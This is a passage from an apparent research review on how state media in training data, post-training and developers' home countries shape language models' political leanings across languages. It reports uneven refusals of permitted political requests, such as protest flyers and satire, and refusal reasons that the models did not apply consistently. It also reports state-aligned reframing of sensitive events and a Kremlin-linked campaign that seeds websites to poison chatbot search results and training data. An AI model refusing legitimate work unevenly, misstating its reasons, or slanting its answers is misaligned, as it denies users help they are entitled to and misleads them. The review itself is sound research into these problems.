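If state control of the media is the cause, the same gap should appear in other countries with a controlled press but not in those with a free press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

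The less free the press, the more often the models favoured the government in the country's own language. In the countries with the freest press, two models showed almost no difference between English and the national language, and the other two were somewhat more critical in the national language. In the rerun with newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. *Cross-National Audit* excludes questions that a model refused in either language, which removed 2.5 per cent of questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

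The correlation is strong enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that state control of the media causes the gap, because countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more independent writing online. The audit also measures a difference between languages, so a large gap for Vietnam could mean that Vietnamese text is overly favorable to the government, that English text is unusually harsh about it, or both.

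Waight and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. The pattern disappeared when they asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so the models don't simply describe all governments more favorably in languages such as Turkmen. Comparing against Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave much the same results, with one exception for Claude Sonnet. A peculiarity of English text is therefore a less likely explanation, though foreign reporting in Spanish may share the slant of foreign reporting in English.

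The 70 per cent rule also excludes Arabic, French and Spanish. Many governments compete in these languages, and an article for readers in one country draws on text from all the others, so the strong correlation may not hold.

### State media in 114 languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another large collection built from Common Crawl, for pages from state outlets' own websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of "state media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and they use the State Media Monitor database to label each outlet as independent or controlled.

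The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
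| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

Norwegian and Belarusian have almost the same share of state media, but the Norwegian state-media pages all come from independent outlets. A controlled outlet can also belong to a foreign government. The database now counts the American broadcasters Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia as controlled, and they have long published in Belarusian and Uyghur for readers whose governments they criticise. Some of the controlled text in those languages may therefore oppose the Belarusian or Chinese government.

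The 0.2 per cent share for Chinese is compatible with the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues found just 12 per cent of their matches on such sites, and 12 per cent of 1.64 per cent is also about 0.2 per cent. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two teams used different collections and lists of sites. The shares in the table leave out official wording that appears on other sites, so they probably understate how far it spreads.

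In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers. Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages also rose partly because the American broadcasters were reclassified. With the database's 2022 labels, it rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

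### When a chatbot reads state media before it answers

State media can also affect a chatbot's answer through the web pages it fetches before replying. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave four models articles from different sources and asked which country each territory belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it.

Articles from one country's state media moved models' answers toward that country's claims. Answers differed most between languages when a model received a question in a claimant's language and English-language articles from that state's media. In that condition, the relative gap in accuracy between the controlling country's language and its rivals' languages exceeded 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. State outlets' English articles may be more one-sided because they address foreigners, or models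 may give more weight to English sources. Li and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations.

When the models could draw on state media from all the claimants at once, their answers agreed more across languages but matched Wikipedia less often. Li and colleagues treat agreement with Wikipedia as accuracy, but when the ownership of land is disputed, using Wikipedia as the standard is partly a choice about whose judgment to accept.

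The test shows what happens when a model's only source is state media, which is rare in English but more likely in languages with little independent reporting. The four models date from 2024, and nobody has yet repeated the test with newer ones.

### How often pro-Kremlin sites turn up

Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and most of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard believed the network's content was written for chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

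Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 English questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim to debunk it.

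All 34 answers with Pravda links came in response to very specific questions, which made up ten of the 13, about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than grooming. The two explanations are more compatible than they suggest, because an operator who publishes thousands of stories that nobody else reports is creating subjects that only its own sites cover. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge in passing that someone can create a void on purpose. Their results do show that an English speaker with an ordinary question was unlikely to see these sites in April 2025.

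Later audits produced higher numbers, partly because they counted more outlets. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The Odessa Journal reported that about 18 per cent of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, and that roughly 25 per cent did when the question was openly manipulative.

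The highest figure comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found that 57 per cent of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited a "state-aligned" outlet. Every prompt told the chatbots to cite their sources. The count included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds and which alone appeared 52 per cent of the time. State Media Monitor also classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, so the label is defensible, but describing the result as "propaganda in most answers" would misrepresent what the chatbots cited.

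Pravda sites or TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in answers to 20 per cent of FDD's neutral questions about Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures. The data-void explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the subject isn't obscure and the first 100 Google results for the same question contained no Pravda site. FDD's explanation is that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages, so a chatbot can find almost nothing on a subject that newspapers cover thoroughly.

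Chatbots can link to a state outlet without repeating its line. In about two-thirds of the answers that linked to Pravda but didn't support the false claim, the chatbots warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. In the rest, they presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports". FDD also found that answers were often more moderate than the pages they cited.

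Text from the Pravda network may also enter future training data. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this text to skew later models, but that remains untested because most of it is newer than the model DFRLab tested. Developers can block a website from a chatbot's searches at once, but they cannot easily remove its text from a trained model. Deliberate attempts to influence AI systems appear to be growing. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes a project by the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency to create thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia aimed at search engines and chatbots.

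None of these audits covered a language such as Belarusian or Khmer, where state media makes up a much larger part of the web. One small test included Russian and Ukrainian. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine, and found that the language of the question affected how likely they were to repeat Russian disinformation. Seven questions are too few to measure the size of that effect.

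The clearest case was Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex. Samokhodskyi reports that when asked in Russian, it answered that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. When asked in English, it refused to answer, according to Euronews (2026). One-sided Russian training text could explain the Russian answers, but the English refusal more likely came from a rule or limit that Yandex set.

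## How a developer's later training and home country change the leaning

If Alice refused to answer in English because of a rule Yandex set, then both the text it learned from and the company's decisions after pretraining affected its politics. Every developer makes such decisions during post-training, and the laws they work under and the people who rate the answers differ between countries.

### How later training moves a political answer

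Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses chosen examples, followed by preference training, which uses ratings. Raters in Hangzhou and San Francisco could prefer different answers about Taiwan, and this difference would affect the model even if nobody had told them to favour a side. Some developers also write rules for good answers and have a second model rate answers against them, so one sentence about "balance" in the rules can affect thousands of ratings.

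Little fine-tuning data is political, but the political part can lean heavily to one side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. In the main pretraining collection, 3.8 per cent of the English documents leaned left and 2.2 per cent leaned right, a ratio of less than two to one. In the fine-tuning examples, the figures were 2.3 and 0.4 per cent, or about six to one.

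Developers also train models to refuse, and a company that runs a model as an online service can add a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. People who download a model avoid the filter but not the trained refusals. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 persists across languages and carries over to distilled models (those trained on R1's answers), so examples alone can apparently pass a political restriction from one model to another.

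Chinese law gives developers there a strong reason to build in such restrictions. Rules issued in 2023 require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for these priorities by changing only the country in a request. Chinese-made models refused political requests more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also especially likely to refuse help with organising people, even for a peaceful gathering in support of the government. Earlier research found the same priority in China's social media censorship, which tolerates a good deal of criticism but suppresses posts that could bring people together.

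General caution about politics wouldn't produce this pattern, because a cautious model would refuse the foreign version just as often. Liu and colleagues still don't attribute the pattern to the law alone, since Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design. The distinction between caution and censorship also matters for safety tests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence operations, finds that censorship explains part of the Chinese models' low compliance.

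### Seven models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it shows what post-training changed. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes this comparison for seven small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), each from a different developer. Four of the developers are Chinese, two are American and one is French.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. They replaced A and B with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight countries (China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela). They asked each model, in English, French and Chinese, to pick the country that had acted more justifiably.

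They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China the first time and its opponent the second time, whereas a model that only reacts to a word or its position will tend to pick the same country twice. To cancel out other biases, they swapped the order of the countries and varied which one was the aggressor. Their main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed as they should. Selecting scenarios by how the tested models answered could exaggerate the effects, but the effects had the same direction when they kept 75 of the 79 scenarios.

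The score is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing China over the other country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +2.91 after post-training. These scores correspond to odds in China's favour of 0.86 to 1 and about 18 to 1, roughly a 21-fold increase. The 95 per cent interval for the post-trained model is wide, between roughly 8 to 1 and 43 to 1, but even the lower end is a strong preference.

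The table gives the scores for all seven models. The last two columns show how far each score moved when the scenarios were in Chinese instead of English. The base scores for the three Western models are derived from the published shifts, and two of those base scores are approximate.

| Model (developer) | Base model, English | After post-training, English | Change in Chinese, base model | Change in Chinese, after post-training |
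|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu, China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan, China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI, China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral, France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | +0.13 | +0.61 |

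In English, six of the seven models (all but Yi) moved toward their maker's side, meaning toward China for Chinese developers and away from China for Western ones. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen and Mistral account for well over half of the total movement.

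Saying that the Western models took their "maker's side" overstates what they did. After post-training, they disfavoured China most in disputes with Indonesia, Canada and Australia, and least in disputes with the United States. Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on France itself in English. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and it did so far more against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78).

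Qwen's preference persisted through several changes to the test. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score from 3.09 to 1.37, but a score of 1.37 still means odds of about 4 to 1. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland.

Qwen's preference was much weaker when it explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Its score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were almost evenly split because it tended to pick answer B whichever country that was. GLM's preference became stronger, moving from −0.10 to −2.47, which is strongly against China. Bladon and Bent ran this test only on the post-trained models, so it can't show how much post-training changed what the models write, which matters more for persuasive articles than a choice between two letters.

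### Was the leaning already there?

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, not pretraining. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that the bias becomes detectable with multiple-choice questions after post-training. A base model may not try to answer such questions. Mistral's base model put only 0.04 per cent of its probability on the two permitted letters. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

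A neutral score can therefore mean either that a base model has no preference or that the test can't detect it. Qwen's base model is better evidence of neutrality than most, because it put 99.8 per cent of its probability on the two letters and still showed no preference. GLM's base model is worse evidence, and it strongly favoured some of the eight countries over others. Post-training reduced these preferences in GLM but increased them in every other model. The developer may already have trained GLM's "base" model on instructions, and Bladon and Bent exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

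Qwen's internal activity also suggests that post-training affects its leaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the Qwen 2.5 base model to reproduce the internal activity of the assistant version on harmless text. The trained model also matched the assistant on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive ones about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Post-training probably changed how Qwen handles these subjects, but Alibaba may not have intended this, since training a model to be helpful or cautious could also shift its preferences between countries.

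The evidence that the leaning comes from pretraining is stronger on ordinary policy issues. Ceron and colleagues asked OLMo 3 about eight such issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, at each stage of its training. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, although its answers were less consistent. Across the eight issues, its positions correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.9. After fine-tuning, the model's positions correlated with those in its fine-tuning examples at 0.96. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had already set the pattern.

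The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because positions in the four pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues studied correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. A model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on almost as well as its own. But post-training does not easily explain why the base model leaned the same way before fine-tuning.

These findings can both be right because the questions are so different. A large collection of English web pages may lean fairly consistently to one side on welfare or the environment, but it can't contain a position on whether China or Indonesia was at fault in an invented airspace incident. Model size may also matter. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning*, the average bias score rose from 12.8 to 28.7 between the base and assistant versions of Llama 8B, but only from 9.2 to 9.4 in the 70B version. The large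 shifts Bladon and Bent found may therefore not occur in the much larger models that most people use.

### What each stage could contribute

When the scenarios were in Chinese, all seven base models moved slightly toward China. If both directions were equally likely, all seven would move the same way only one time in 64. After post-training, five moved toward China and two away. The average shift was 0.20 larger than in the base models, but the shifts varied so much between models that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). With only seven models, the test could also have missed a real difference.

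Pretraining could make a model's leaning depend on the language it is answering in, partly because of the state media that Waight and colleagues traced in Chinese web text. Post-training could make the leaning also depend on the developer, by moving answers in every language toward what that developer rewards. If both happen, models from all developers would be friendlier to China when answering in Chinese, and Chinese models would be friendlier to China than Western ones whatever the language.

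However, pretraining and post-training could each produce both effects. If a developer hires Chinese raters for its Chinese examples and American raters for its English ones, post-training can create a gap between languages. A developer can also choose pretraining text that suits its home market, which would create an effect of the maker before post-training begins. The small shift in the base models could also come from the wording of the Chinese scenarios. Claude translated them in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could have prompted answers friendlier to China.

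The largest language effects are also hard to interpret. Mistral's score on France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, but the model put only 9 per cent of its probability on the two letters in English, compared with 60 per cent in French. The two scores therefore describe very different shares of its likely replies, and the rise may not mean that a French model takes France's side in its own language.

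A better experiment would start with two base models that differ mainly in their pretraining text, and train a copy of each on each of two sets of post-training examples and ratings, one from a Chinese developer and one from an American developer. Researchers would then ask the four resulting assistants the same questions in Chinese and English. If pretraining causes the language effect, the gap between the Chinese and English answers should depend on the base model and stay the same across post-training sets. If post-training causes the maker effect, switching sets should move the answers in both languages by about the same amount.

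Commercial developers seldom release the material needed to test this. Researchers can partly test it with open models, using the copies that developers save at each stage of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested copies of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, for social stereotypes. The bias score was 0.591 after fine-tuning, 0.599 after preference training and 0.594 near the end of the last stage, so the later stages hardly changed it. Repeating this with political questions in Chinese and English would show when each effect appears, though only for one developer's methods.

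### Home country against prompt language

With finished commercial models, researchers can only compare developers' countries and prompt languages. Lim and Röttger found that language had a slightly larger effect than country, but the balance depended on the subject. GPT-4o-mini's texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese. The developer's country mattered more on subjects such as American influence in Latin America and the American response to natural disasters. Lim and Röttger treat the effect of country as purely descriptive because they couldn't separate it from the effect of the developer's training data.

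In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for models that agree with almost anything by presenting each statement in two opposing versions. For example, one version was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the reverse. They scored answers from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-American), so a model that agreed equally with both versions averaged zero. The 2026 version of the paper covers five Chinese models, five American models (including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one European model.

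All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so most of the Mandarin effect doesn't come from using a language other than English. Across English and Mandarin, the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12, a gap of 0.87 (lower scores are more pro-China). The effects of language and origin are roughly additive, so an American model asked in Mandarin would score about −0.3, much the same as a Chinese model asked in English.

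The 19,712 responses all concern just seven pairs of statements, on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Guey and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back, but any bias left in the Chinese wording could have shifted all 11 models' responses in the same direction, and the Portuguese test wouldn't reveal it. The gap between American and Chinese models also varied by subject, from 0.14 points on the dominance of the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan.

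In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations that each model supports (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the author probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire that asks models for their opinions. However, a model's leaning may also affect how it reads a description, so the ratings can reflect slant in the judging as well as in the writing.

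Both language and region affected the ratings. Western models were more favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to figures associated with Russia or the Soviet Union. The starkest contrast was between American models writing in English and Chinese models writing in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because these models differed in both language and developer, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

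Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to figures who stood for national sovereignty and centralised authority. Alibaba's Qwen seemed aimed at an international audience, and Baidu's model at a Chinese one. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure what the makers believe, so their results don't show that the models share their makers' beliefs, although the paper's title suggests it. They also didn't try to identify causes. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports that Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

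The language effect extends beyond Chinese politics. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight American, Chinese and European models to rate the leaders of 197 countries, using questions adapted from opinion polls. The models rated authoritarian leaders significantly more favourably in Mandarin than in English.

### Fewer refusals, more official framing

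A developer can satisfy a political restriction by making a model refuse to answer, or by making it answer in a way that officials would accept. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured both behaviors in seven Chinese and two Western models that can read images. They collected 21,708 responses, most of them descriptions of politically sensitive pictures. An LLM judge marked a response as "state-aligned" if it advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by describing tanks on a Beijing avenue in 1989 as a military parade.

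The judge found such framing in 15.98 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85 per cent of responses to English ones. Every model, including the two Western ones, used it more often in Chinese. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, at 3.38 per cent against 4.87 per cent, so counting only refusals would make the models look freer in Chinese.

The effect of the developer's home country was less certain. Chinese models produced state-aligned framing in 12.89 per cent of responses and Western models in 3.98 per cent, a ratio of about 3.2. With a second judge and with human raters, the ratio was only 1.6, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant after correction. Both judges missed more than half of the responses that human raters marked as state-aligned, so the percentages are probably too low.

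Yang and colleagues argue that government policy explains the origin gap better than training data does, because the gap was 12.5 percentage points for sensitive images and 3.2 for less sensitive ones. But a model that had only learned from Chinese web pages could also show this pattern, because Chinese censors are much more likely to remove text about sensitive events than text about harmless ones. Yang and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether their language effect comes from pretraining or post-training.

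The table compares the average effects of language and origin in studies where both can be estimated. The studies use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Comparison | Measure | English to Chinese | Western-made to Chinese-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Röttger | Distance between sets of stance labels | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Guey and colleagues | Points toward China on a scale from −2 to +2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
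| Yang and colleagues | Rise in state-aligned framing | 10.1 percentage points | 8.9 percentage points |
| Bladon and Bent, after post-training | Log-odds toward China | 0.52 | 2.15 |

Language and origin have similar effects in the first three rows, but origin has about four times the effect of language in the last row. Qwen and Mistral account for much of that difference. The choice of topics probably matters too, because Bladon and Bent's invented incidents leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which Chinese-language text is most likely to follow an official line.

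The comparison also depends on what researchers measure. Yang and colleagues point out that Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who compared nine text models on 145 political questions, found that a model's origin had a much larger effect than the language. Pan and Xu measured refusals, answer length and complete inaccuracy. A study of refusals would tend to find a larger effect of origin, because a trained refusal can work in any language, while the wording of an answer depends more on the text a model has learned from in that language.

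Newer models may use state-aligned framing more often and refuse less. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, state-aligned framing rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 per cent of responses. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and 2.0 per cent before rising to 4.6. The newest model is also larger than the first and has a different design, so changes in post-training may not be the only cause. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice when a model describes a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre.

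## What happens when a model is asked to persuade

Most of the results so far describe a model's default leaning, which appears when nobody tells it which side to take. People who want persuasive content usually specify a side, and that instruction mostly overrides the default, as it did in the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues.

A stance classifier would find little difference between models, or between languages, in persuasive text written to order, because the text takes the requested side. A model's default leaning can still affect how readily it writes for each side and how well it argues. Suppose a campaign asks for one essay in favour of a carbon tax and another against it. Both essays take the requested side, but the second opens with a warning about misinformation, makes two arguments instead of five and gets a figure wrong. A classifier would label both essays correctly and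 miss these differences.

### Where the default can still show

Refusals are the easiest sign of political leaning to count. A model may refuse to write for one side, or refuse one side more often than the other. The side it refuses more often isn't always the one it opposes by default. The models in the Swedish study tended to favour proposals by default, but they followed instructions to argue against a proposal more reliably than instructions to argue for one.

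A model can also comply but hedge, by adding caveats or a paragraph for the other side. The useful figure is the difference in hedging between the two sides, because hedging both equally isn't a political leaning. Quality is harder to score because it includes depth of argument and strength of evidence. The uneven pairs that Amayuelas and colleagues found on gender, immigration and climate change differ mostly in quality.

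Accuracy needs a separate check, since a fluent, detailed essay can be full of false claims. Claims are harder to check in languages with few reliable sources online, and a fact-checker who can't verify one may be tempted to mark it false.

The choice of arguments is the hardest to measure. A case against immigration can rest on wages, housing, crime or national culture, which appeal to different readers. A model might write a long, accurate essay using only the arguments that supporters of immigration find least objectionable. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a suitable standard, the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires a model to present each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Only people who hold those views in the relevant country can really judge this, because a Hungarian conservative may not recognise an American conservative's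 case.

To compare languages, a researcher can calculate the gap between the two sides in each language and then subtract one gap from the other. For refusals in Polish and English, this is

language effect = (Polish "for" − Polish "against") − (English "for" − English "against")

Suppose a model refuses 2 per cent of "for" requests and 6 per cent of "against" requests in English, and 10 and 14 per cent respectively in Polish. It refuses more often in Polish, but the gap is 4 points in both languages, so the language effect is zero. If it instead refused 24 per cent of "against" requests in Polish, the effect would be −10 points, meaning that the "against" side's disadvantage is 10 points larger in Polish than in English. The same calculation works for hedges and factual errors.

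Such a comparison needs a lot of text because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 100 separate requests in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on that 10-point effect would be nearly 12 points, so the effect could be due to chance. With 400 requests in each group, the margin would fall to about 6 points.

### Asking for criticism of political leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed test of how refusals vary with the country being criticised. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six companies on ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

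For each place, researchers chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. They asked for a protest flyer criticising the target and a limerick satirising it, and repeated each request five times. They also asked for opinions and for material about violence. All the requests were in English. The researchers counted a neutral or flattering flyer or limerick as a refusal. The automated labels matched human ones 97 per cent of the time.

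On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
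| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Of the other two models, GPT-5 mini refused about 31 per cent of requests about permissive places and Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 55 per cent. The overall average implies that they refused roughly two-thirds of requests about restrictive places. These estimates use the Board's separate figures for Taiwan, which match its other results only if the Google and DeepSeek models' labels were swapped with each other, and the two OpenAI models' labels were too.

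The overall gap comes from only some of the models. GPT-5.2 was cautious but treated both groups alike, while Google's two Gemini models behaved quite differently from each other. In a statistical model that allowed for differences among models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because the study covers only ten places.

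The results for named leaders show that the models didn't simply protect authoritarian leaders and criticise Western ones. The next table shows how many of five requests for a protest flyer the models refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (Britain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
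| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | Not reported | 5 | 5 |

Gemini and Llama criticised Erdoğan every time, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president. Claude mostly refused to criticise Lai, the elected president of Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech. Across all ten models, Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Taiwan's laws can't explain that. The models may have learned to treat any political question about Taiwan as sensitive, or to avoid subjects that anger Beijing, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

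The reasons the models gave for refusing are not reliable evidence either. Claude Sonnet refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan on the grounds that it can't target any political figure "regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to write flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, even though the requests came from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

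Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. Liu and colleagues similarly found that Chinese-made models were especially reluctant to help people organise, but here most of the American models showed the same pattern. One innocent explanation is that refusing protects the user, who could go to prison for handing out such a flyer in Bangkok.

The opinion questions partly support this explanation. When the models gave a yes-or-no answer, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 per cent came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers for permissive places.

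Llama is the clearest example of a model whose refusals and opinions suggest opposite leanings. It refused every flyer about Xi, which on its own would suggest that it favoured Beijing, but whenever it answered the question of whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no. The refusals matter more to anyone who wants a flyer, because the model supplies criticism of some governments and not of others.

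DeepSeek's answers were less ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its usable responses, and DeepSeek-R1 was in 84 per cent of 56. R1 was favourable to those of Turkey only 2 per cent of the time, so it did not favour restrictive governments in general. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), an audit of how four models rate world leaders, similarly found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

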